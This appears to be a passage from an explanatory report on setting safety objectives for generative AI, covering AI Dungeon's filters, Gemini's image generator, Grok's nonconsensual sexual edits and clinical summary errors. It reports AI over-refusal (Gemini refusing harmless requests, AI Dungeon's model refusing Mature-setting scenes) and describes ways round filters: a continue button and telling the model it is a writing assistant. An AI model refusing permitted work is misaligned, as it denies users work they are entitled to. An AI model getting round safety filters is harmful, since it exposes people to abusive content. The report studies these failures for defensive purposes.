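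Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players. The next day it published a fairly narrow definition of what it wanted to stop: sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appear to be minors. But the filter also flagged text outside that definition. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting it off. One player told Vice that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word, and had stopped the player, in the role of a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. Walton said these flags were errors. Players also posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

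The first version of the system banned players automatically, so some lost their accounts as well as their scenes. A few of them had not written the offending text. Players found unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune its model, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's base model contained some too. Because of this material, the game could produce a prohibited scene by itself. Latitude removed the material from its own training data and trained a new model, which addressed one cause of the problem that filtering players' words could not.

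### When human review adds a risk

Human review at Latitude created a new harm because the reviewers were reading private stories, whereas a clinician who checks a summary at Changi General Hospital can prevent harm to a patient. Latitude said its staff would stop reading if the filter had flagged a story by mistake, but might look through the player's other stories for similar content if the flag seemed correct.

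One AI Dungeon player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. He downloaded several hundred thousand adventures, analysed 188,000 of them, and reported that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. A word count is a crude measure, but the result shows how sensitive players' stories were.

An invented example shows why reviewers would mostly have read innocent stories. OpenAI said at the time that the game had more than 20,000 players a day. Suppose that 20,000 players each received 50 replies, and that one reply in 10,000 contained prohibited content. Suppose also that the filter caught 95% of prohibited replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. On an average day:

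| | Prohibited replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

About 99% of the flagged replies would be innocent, even though the filter is right about 99% of the time. Each player would get a false alarm every two days on average. A developer who tests a filter on equal numbers of allowed and prohibited passages won't see this high share of false alarms, because prohibited content is much rarer in real use.

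In May 2021, someone posted about 100 clippings from players' stories on the forum 4chan, which showed that the danger to privacy was real. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* that the clippings came from a contractor who was labelling data to help OpenAI detect sexual text about children, and that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, though nobody published it.

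The company lost goodwill as a result. Utah Business reported that the game's Google Play rating had fallen from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. NovelAI, a rival that used an open model outside OpenAI's control, gained over 6,000 members on its Discord chat server within days, before it had a product to test.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that Latitude and OpenAI agreed in August 2021 that when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Players could continue, although these models were slower. Latitude ended manual review of stories the same month.

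According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude no longer flags, suspends or bans anyone for unpublished single-player stories. Instead, it restricts what the model can write, including content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

### When to block a passage

A filter makes two kinds of mistake, and a developer has to decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other. Let *p* be the chance that a passage would be harmful in this product. Blocking a harmless passage costs *B*, which includes the user's frustration and the lost scene. Letting a harmful passage through costs *L*. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × B, and the expected cost of letting the passage through is p × L. The developer should block when letting it through would cost more:

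**p × L > (1 − p) × B**

**p > B / (B + L)**

The developer can use any unit of harm, because the decision depends only on how many wrongful blocks would be as bad as one harmful passage. For violence in an adult story, the two mistakes might be equally bad, since a reader who dislikes a scene can delete it and a writer who loses one can try again. In a family app, one brutal scene shown to a small child might be as bad as 20 wrongful blocks. The table compares how the two products should treat a violent scene that has a 20% chance of harming its reader.

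| | Adult story | Family app |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful block (B) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a harmful passage (L) | 1 | 20 |
| Block when the chance of harm exceeds | 50% | 4.8% |
| Expected cost of blocking the scene | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of letting it through | 0.2 | 4 |
| Decision | Let through | Block |

The developer can change *B* by changing what happens after a block. In April 2021, a false alarm could lead to a ban or a stranger reading the player's stories. If those consequences made a wrongful block ten times as bad in the family app, the cut-off would rise from 4.8% to 33%, and the developer would have to let through much more of the harmful text.

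AI Dungeon now generates several possible replies to each input, and if one fails the filter, the player sees another. If discarding a harmless reply is a tenth as bad as interrupting the story, the cut-off for an adult story falls from 50% to about 9%. The filter can be much stricter because most players will never notice its mistakes. This only works if the alternatives are good. If the filter rejects every reply in which a villain does something cruel, the player gets an unbroken story with an unconvincing villain.

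### Why the hard gate is separate

The blocking rule lets some harmful passages through to avoid blocking too many harmless ones. In the family app, a passage with a 4% chance of being harmful gets through, so one in 25 such passages will be harmful. That may be acceptable for a sword fight that is a little too bloody, but no developer should make this trade-off for sexual content involving minors.

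Setting a very large value for *L* doesn't solve the problem. As *L* grows, the cut-off approaches zero. No filter can completely rule out that a passage is harmful, so a cut-off of zero would block the whole game.

A hard gate begins with a definition of content that must never appear, regardless of age setting, subscription or plot. The filter that enforces it still needs a cut-off and will still make mistakes. The developer should choose the cut-off by testing how much prohibited text gets past, then reduce false alarms with a better filter and limit their harm with milder consequences. Latitude's zero-tolerance policy was reasonable in 2021, but the company's filter could not distinguish references to children from references to computers.

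Players may be able to bypass AI Dungeon's current filter for sexual content involving minors. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that the filter is not always accurate, so a player who thinks it has made a mistake can press a button to continue. The game then sends the story anonymously for review. A player whose story was correctly flagged can press the same button, so the filter only blocks this content if it also checks what the model writes next. Latitude should test whether it does.

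### Google's toolkit and filters

Google's guidance for developers, the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, applies the same idea to written policies. An app that suggests family activities might prohibit violent content, while one that summarises users' science-fiction ideas might allow it because so many stories in the genre are violent. Google also suggests considering exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content. It advises developers to write detailed policies with examples, because people rating outputs will disagree about which ones break a vague policy.

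The toolkit's sample policies would need changes for a fiction tool. One bans any reference to sexual acts, which would stop the science-fiction app from summarising a plot about an affair. Google offers these policies as examples to use only where they suit the product.

Google also provides adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content in applications built on its Gemini models. According to Google's guide to the Gemini API, the filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers can block only content rated high ("block few"), medium and above ("block some") or low and above ("block most"). Google gives the example of a developer writing video-game dialogue, who might allow more content rated as dangerous. Protections against content that endangers children are always on.

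A passage can be more likely to be unsafe than another but less severe. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The filter might be more confident that the punch is unsafe, although the slashing is more violent. Google's business platform can also take severity into account. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the platform's default method scores each passage for both probability and severity, and blocks it if either score reaches the chosen level. The ratings in this table are invented to show the difference.

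| Sentence | Probability | Severity | Probability only, "block some" | Both scores, block only high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot punched me." | Medium | Low | Blocked | Allowed |
| "The robot slashed me up." | Low | High | Allowed | Blocked |

The blocking rule would combine probability and severity, with a lower probability cut-off for more severe content. Neither method follows it exactly. Filtering by probability alone treats every passage in a category as equally harmful. Using both scores protects against severe content, but it can block a gruesome passage even when the filter assigns it a very low probability of being unsafe.

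Google's probability also differs from the *p* in the rule because its filter doesn't account for whether the reader is an adult horror fan or a six-year-old. A developer can adjust for this by asking people to judge whether a few hundred scenes suit the product's actual audience, then running the scenes through each setting to see which results in the least total harm from errors.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the adjustable filters on the business platform are off unless the developer turns them on. That suits a horror writer's tool, but the family app would have no filter for violence until someone changed the setting. The platform's web console uses only probability scores, so a developer who tests a setting may get different results there than in the finished application.

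### What OpenAI and Latitude allow now

OpenAI separates rules that nobody outside the company can override from defaults that users and developers can change. It writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it limits intellectual freedom only where it believes this is necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. For example, users can ask for insulting jokes about themselves because the rule against abuse is a default.

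Erotica and extreme gore are more restricted. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* allows them only in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts, and neither users nor developers can override this. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks for a "steamy" story about two people having sex on a train. The model should write about their attraction without explicit detail, even though a short story is presumably artistic. Novelists can, however, ask the model to translate an explicit scene they have written or correct its grammar, as long as the model adds nothing explicit and the scene does not involve minors.

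OpenAI has been promising to relax these limits for some time. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* reported that, eight months after loosening its written policy, the company announced it would allow erotica. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode", had no launch date for it, and still restricted erotica.

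Latitude lets AI Dungeon players choose between Safe, Moderate and Mature settings, which it compares to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Safe is the default, and players must confirm they are at least 18 to choose Mature. An outside company's software scores the model's replies, and the game replaces any that exceed the player's setting or tells the player there was a problem. Latitude adopted this system after players complained that the old safe mode still let uncomfortable scenes through.

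Published stories have separate ratings. This is how AI Dungeon's community guidelines treat violence:

| Rating | Suitable for | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All ages | Pirates sink a ship and capture its captain, with no major injury |
| Teen | 13 and over | Characters can be hurt or killed, but without gore |
| Mature | 17 and over | Murder, war and serious injury in detail, without glamour |
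| Unrated | 18 and over | Graphic gore and torture in fantasy |

Explicit sex between consenting adults is also allowed under the Unrated label. Players cannot publish hate speech, content that glorifies suicide, or characters who claim to give professional medical or legal advice. They can publish stories in which fictional races hate each other, such as dwarves who loathe elves. Private stories are exempt from all these rules except the ban on the sexual exploitation of children, so whether a private adventure can produce a working drug recipe seems to depend on which model the player chose.

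### Measuring over-refusal

Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but gives no figure. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests designed to cover as much of the *Model Spec* as possible, with a few examples for each part. These can reveal that a model misapplies a rule, but there are too few to measure how often it refuses legitimate crime fiction.

A developer could measure over-refusal by testing the model on several hundred scenes that the product should write, such as a murder, a battlefield amputation and a racist character whom the story condemns. The developer should count softened replies as well as refusals, because a model can accept the murder scene but have the murderer change his mind. If the model refuses 5% of these scenes, a player who writes 60 of them can expect three interruptions.

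The test has to cover the whole application, because a developer who tested only the filter would miss refusals that come from the underlying model. In AI Dungeon, the model may reply that it can't continue the story even when the player's setting is Mature. This is over-refusal, though AI Dungeon calls it a "model hallucination" and advises players to try again or tell the model that it is a writing assistant.

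### How much freedom to allow

One argument for giving users wide freedom is that a private story about invented adults has no real victim, even if it depicts a murder. A realistic image of a real person, by contrast, can harm that person. Wrongful blocks also affect real people, including survivors who want to write about what happened to them. Strict rules may also just send users to other products, as NovelAI's growth suggests. These are good reasons to allow dark themes, but they give a developer little reason to drop a hard gate, because it is responsible for what its own product writes.

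The first argument against this approach is about consent. Someone who buys a horror novel knows roughly what to expect, but a player who starts an adventure as a princess does not know what the model will write. The Utah Business reporter started that adventure with safe mode off, and the story quickly turned graphic. Walton wanted to help players avoid unwanted content rather than ban it for everyone. That principle is sound if the controls work, but for several years Latitude's controls did not work well enough.

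Children are a harder problem because a box that asks players to confirm their age stops only those who answer honestly. OpenAI says its principles for users under 18 put their safety ahead of other goals when they conflict. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits on self-harm and on romantic or sexual conversations. Two months later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). If a version built for teenagers can fail such tests, an adult fiction tool with a tick-box is unlikely to protect the teenagers who get in.

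Adult players who choose dark fiction should have most of the freedom they would have with a blank page. The privacy that protects them also means that staff won't notice if a story turns into a real cry for help, but software can respond without anyone reading the story. If a character's goodbye letter starts to include details of the player's own life, the game could step outside the fiction, ask whether the player is safe and show a helpline number. A player who was only writing fiction would find this irritating but could dismiss the message and carry on, so *B* would be small and it would be reasonable to ask even when the chance of danger was low.

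## Gemini and Grok: image generators that depict people

AI Dungeon's players mostly write about invented characters, but an image generator can also depict real people, living or dead. In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users received historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Within three weeks of the launch, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

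### Why Google wanted a range of people

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google tuned the generator to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog, he wrote, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Showing a range of people suits open-ended requests like these, since many different pictures would be right. If the generator made every footballer white, each picture would be acceptable, but together they would give a false impression of who plays football.

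A request for Vikings doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the historical context largely determines it. Raghavan admitted that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became too cautious and began refusing harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive, although Google hadn't wanted it to refuse to depict any group. In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offensive and biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more testing (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2024).

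Raghavan called Gemini "a creativity and productivity tool" that might be unreliable, but he also wrote that it tries to give factual responses. Users therefore had reason to expect both creative and factual images. A designer might want Vikings played by a modern theatre company, while a teacher might want to show a class what a longship's crew looked like. Google's tuning applied the same objective, showing a range of people, to both requests.

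### An objective that depends on the request

Google's aim could be written as an objective that pictures of people should show a range of ethnicities, ages and sexes. A tester can check this by generating 200 pictures of doctors and counting how many show people from each group. But Gemini's pictures of ethnically diverse Vikings would pass the same test, even though they were historically inaccurate.

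Adding "unless the user specifies otherwise" covers two requests that Raghavan says Gemini should follow exactly, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". It doesn't cover the Vikings, because the user didn't specify their race, so the objective also needs an exception for settings where history or culture determines who was there.

Because of this exception, the tester has to check each picture for historical accuracy, as well as measure the range of people across many pictures. Suppose the tuning gives each picture a 30% chance of showing someone who could not have been there. A user who asks for four pictures then has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one that is wrong. A set of pictures can also mislead by being too uniform, such as one showing only white soldiers in the French army of the First World War, which included many West Africans.

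A user's stated creative purpose should take priority over historical accuracy, so that the designer can get the theatre company she asked for. If the purpose is unclear, the generator can produce a historically accurate image and also offer an imaginative one.

For a named living person, accuracy is no longer the main concern, because a better likeness can make the harm worse. Google had tuned Gemini to avoid depicting real people. A product that allows such pictures needs an objective that protects the person in them. The complete objective might look like this:

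| Request | Example | Objective | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "A doctor at work" | A range of people across many pictures | Count who appears in 200 pictures |
| Specified | "A white veterinarian with a dog" | The picture matches the request, and refusals don't depend on the group | Change only the group named and compare refusals |
| Historical | "A Viking crew" | Each picture fits the historical evidence unless the user asks for invention | Historians mark each picture |
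| Real, living person | "The prime minister at the beach" | No sexualised image without the person's consent | Hostile prompts, with a hard gate |

The test for specified requests resembles Fairly AI's audit of the hiring tool, which changed only the candidate's sex and race. Running this test before launch could have shown whether Gemini refused requests for white people more often than requests for people of other races.

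This approach depends on the product classifying each request correctly. A request for "a pope" could mean an invented pope, a medieval one or the present one. If the product misclassifies the request, it applies the wrong objective, so developers should test the classification as well as the images.

### Grok and other people's photographs

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it on its own website and app or on X, the social network Musk also controls. Its image-editing scandal involved images of real people, most of whom had not requested the edits.

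The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how the feature developed. In March 2025, xAI let people ask Grok's public account on X to generate images, and about a month later to edit existing ones. In July it introduced a model that better preserved the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

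Users began asking Grok to edit photographs of strangers to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly, often directly below the original photograph. One woman replied to an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". On 28 December, the account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. Three days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

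### Estimates of scale

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues did so for The New York Times. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed a sample for the non-profit AI Forensics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's figures.

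| | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million, including some 23,000 of children |

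All three used AI to classify the images. Conger and colleagues checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100. The estimates of 41% and 65% are compatible because The New York Times counted only images of women, while the Center also counted men and children, and included anyone in swimwear or underwear.

The Center based its figure for children on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error. Even the lower figure is appalling, and an objective for this material should not depend on the exact number.

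None of these methods shows how many adults had consented. They would count a woman who asked to see herself in a swimsuit the same way as one whose photograph a stranger had altered. More direct evidence comes from a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who collected about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters of them asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, the Guardian reported. The sample is small and may not represent all requests.

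Bouchaud also found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. This figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, so it doesn't measure nonconsensual editing. The software recognised public figures in only 6% of the images, so most of the people affected were probably private individuals or minor celebrities.

### Consent, identifiability and publication

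An objective that covers only users, as Google's definition of safety does, would miss nearly all of this harm, because the user got the picture they asked for and may have been happy with it. The expected-harm formula also needs to change. Its third term is the chance that someone relies on a bad output, but a sexualised image can humiliate a person even if every viewer knows it is fake. For these images, the developer should instead estimate how likely the product is to depict a real person without consent, how many people will see the result and how it will affect the person depicted.

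Consent can make the difference between a harmless edit and abuse, but software can't detect it from a photograph. The account owner can't always give it, because people post pictures of their friends, colleagues and children. The Canadian Commissioner's office found that someone who shares a holiday photograph wouldn't reasonably expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and that the companies therefore needed express consent, which they had no process for obtaining. A sensible default is to assume that nobody in an uploaded photograph has agreed to a sexualised version, and to refuse to make one of a child whatever permission is given.

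Whether an image harms a particular person depends on whether viewers can identify them. If someone puts a colleague's face on an invented body in a bikini, the colleague can lose a job or be blackmailed with the image. The better likenesses from July 2025 therefore made the harm more severe. Blurring the face would not always help, because viewers can still tell who the image depicts when it is posted as a reply to that person's own post.

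Easy publication makes harm both more severe and more likely. Images from Grok's public account were visible to everyone by default, whereas other people could see images from the app or website only if the user shared them. On the public account, a user could create a picture and show it to the victim's friends and followers with one short request. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's output in nine days was far larger, although videos and still images aren't directly comparable.

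Even a filter that blocked 99% of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women would have let through 18,000, or 2,000 a day. A developer therefore also needs measures that reduce the number of attempts, such as not letting users edit strangers' photographs and not publishing edits automatically.

Severity also depends on who the image depicts. In November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that Grok removed her hijab in images below her post, and that this targeted her religious identity. The court has not tested these claims. A filter that checks only for nudity could allow such an image, because uncovered hair is normal in most photographs.

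A better objective would be that the product never creates a sexualised or degrading image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether or not they use the product. This objective needs a hard gate and a time limit for removing any image that gets through.

### The restrictions left some routes open

On 8 January, X began allowing only paying users to generate images through Grok's account. This greatly reduced the number of images, but a paying customer could still do the same harm. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for pictures of real people in clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

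The measures had a clear effect on the public account. The share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half to about 10% by mid-January, according to AI Forensics data cited by the Canadian Commissioner's office. But the January restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

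In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. (A *deepfake* is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording, often of a real person.) The same month, the Canadian Commissioner's office acknowledged that the companies now had several layers of safeguards, but found that the companies hadn't shown how well the safeguards worked.

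X told the office that it had removed 126 posts following reports from Canadian users, but xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images made on its own app and website. Without a count of failures, a company can't tell whether it has met its objective. Complaints are a poor substitute, because people who don't use X may never learn that an image of them exists.

### Who is responsible

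*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account initially blamed "lapses in safeguards". X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The companies later told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed their safeguards. They also argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate, and that the companies didn't need the consent of the people depicted because users were making the images for personal and artistic purposes.

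People who ask for such images are to blame. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and deals with one user at a time. The Canadian office rejected the companies' argument because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It found that the companies had broken Canada's privacy law. The companies disagreed, saying that they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abuse.

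Misuse of this kind was also foreseeable. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item" without considering the image generator. Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of users.

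### The free-expression argument

From 1 August 2026, Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make nonconsensual sexualised images, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports that the US Justice Department supported xAI, saying the law went much further than federal law and could stifle AI. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression also thought some of the law's wording was too broad.

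A broadly worded prohibition risks blocking legitimate images. A company facing a $500,000 fine for each mistake might block every picture of a politician, including a cartoonist's mockery of a president in swimming trunks. A strict filter could also stop a woman from editing her own beach photographs. These are reasons to define the prohibited images narrowly and to let people appeal. They are much weaker reasons to let a stranger make an image undressing a private individual, who bears all the harm without any benefit. A company can also refuse to make such images even if no law requires it to.

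In September, Judge Donovan Frank left the ban in force while the case continues. He hadn't yet decided the First Amendment question, but found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He noted that such images can stay online forever, and that Minnesota had concluded it was not enough to act against users after the images had spread.

### Regulators and other courts

Regulators have been slow to act. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had reached no finding on those duties (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission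 was still investigating X in December.

The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes applies to intimate images of identifiable people, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards before they offer a system in the EU. Safety objectives should also be set before release. But Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, describes the wording as covering intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. If so, many of Grok's bikini images might fall outside the ban, and a developer who only followed the law would still allow them.

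Victims have also sued. A California judge let a group of women keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September, xAI failed to get a proposed class action over such images paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Suing over a humiliating image can draw more attention to it, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of victims.

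### Severity, reversibility and remedy

| | Gemini, 2024 | Grok, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main people harmed | Users, and groups that the images or refusals offended | People in the photographs, many of them not users |
| Severity | Offence, false history and unjustified refusals | Psychological, reputational and financial harm, including to children |
| Reversibility | Users can usually discard the picture and find an accurate one | Copies can spread and stay online |
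| First major remedy | Stop all generation of people | Limit one route to paying users |

Gemini's failure was still worth preventing. A false picture can mislead students, and a refusal that depends on someone's ethnicity is insulting. But for most errors of this kind, a developer can set a tolerable error rate and lower it after release. A developer can't take that approach with sexualised images of real people, because each failure may do lasting harm to someone who never agreed to the risk.

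Google's pause caused a great deal of over-refusal because it blocked every harmless request for a picture of a person. That was reasonable while the company worked on the fault. The case for a pause was much stronger for Grok. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the Canadian Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they had proper safeguards. xAI agreed to some of his recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. A narrower pause, covering only edits to photographs of real people, would still have let users make landscapes and invented characters.

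A pause doesn't help people whose images are already public. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that when she reported images of herself, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The developer should remove a reported image for everyone, search for copies and keep evidence for the police. It may also have to check its training data. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok.

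## Summaries of medical consultations and asylum interviews

A summariser can also harm people who never use it. A doctor may use one to write up a consultation, or an official to summarise an asylum interview, and the patient or claimant may never see the text. Summarising is riskier than it sounds, even though the facts are already in the source. If the doctor prescribes from the note or the official relies on the summary, a fact the model left out can do as much damage as one it invented.

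### Errors in 450 clinical notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in 18 experiments, each on 25 consultations. Most of the consultations were mock GP appointments, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes. Fifty doctors, paid £5 a note, marked the results. Two doctors marked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

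The doctors checked every sentence in the notes for statements that the transcript didn't support (hallucinations), and every sentence in the transcripts for relevant facts missing from the note (omissions). They graded an error as *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
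|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. That is true when comparing a single hallucination with a single omission. But major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations, so a developer who looked only at the share of each error type that was major could work on the wrong problem.

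About 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications. About 30% were *negations*, in which the note contradicted something relevant that came up in the consultation. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

These rates average good and bad set-ups, including one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so they don't describe any one product. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes a note-taking product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and theirs matches the lowest. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, in which only one study analysed the risks to patients.

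Omissions remain the more common problem in some newer work. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested models that turned structured health records into lists of a patient's medicines. Missing medicines were a bigger problem than wrongly listed ones for every model and every data format.

### What changed when the instructions changed

Asgari and colleagues used each experiment's results to plan the next. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes for four of the set-ups.

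| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template and brief style advice (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Template and detailed style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Model extracts a list of facts, then writes the note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed data fields, style rules and fixed headings (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The instructions in experiment 3 warned the model that every decision was "life or death". Experiment 8 replaced the warning with specific orders, such as to list the symptoms a patient denied having and always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. Errors fell sharply, but several parts of the instructions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

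Extracting the facts before writing the note made every kind of error more common, and the team did not pursue it further. A developer therefore needs to test each change on finished notes, even if the change seems sensible.

The best result was no major omissions in 25 notes, but the true rate could be as high as 11% of notes at the 95% confidence level. The team also compared versions on the same consultations, so the instructions that did best may suit those consultations better than new ones.

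Asgari and colleagues report that their model's best notes had fewer errors than human ones, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. But different reviewers count errors differently, so the team's own comparison is fairer. In that comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

### The English health service's safety method

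In July 2026 the UK's medicines regulator confirmed that some products that only transcribe and summarise consultations for a clinician to review are not medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). These products must still meet the health service's own safety standards. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* describes two standards that are mandatory under a 2012 law. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or practice that uses it. A consultation on improving both standards closed in September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

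NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The hospital or practice appoints a clinical safety officer and lists the hazards, which can include missing information, wrong information and late output. For example, the software might record a patient's question "what if it's cancer?" as a diagnosis, or transcribe a strong regional accent incorrectly. The manufacturer has to supply its own safety report.

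Each hazard goes into a *hazard log*. Medelic, a software company, lists the entries: the hazard and the harm it could cause, a first rating of severity and likelihood, the controls, the risk that remains, and whether that risk is acceptable. The ratings usually come from a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. Asgari and colleagues used five levels of severity, which they adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. In simplified form:

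| Severity | Physical harm |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several patients die or suffer permanent, life-changing harm |
| Major | One patient dies or suffers such harm, or several have severe injuries but should soon recover |
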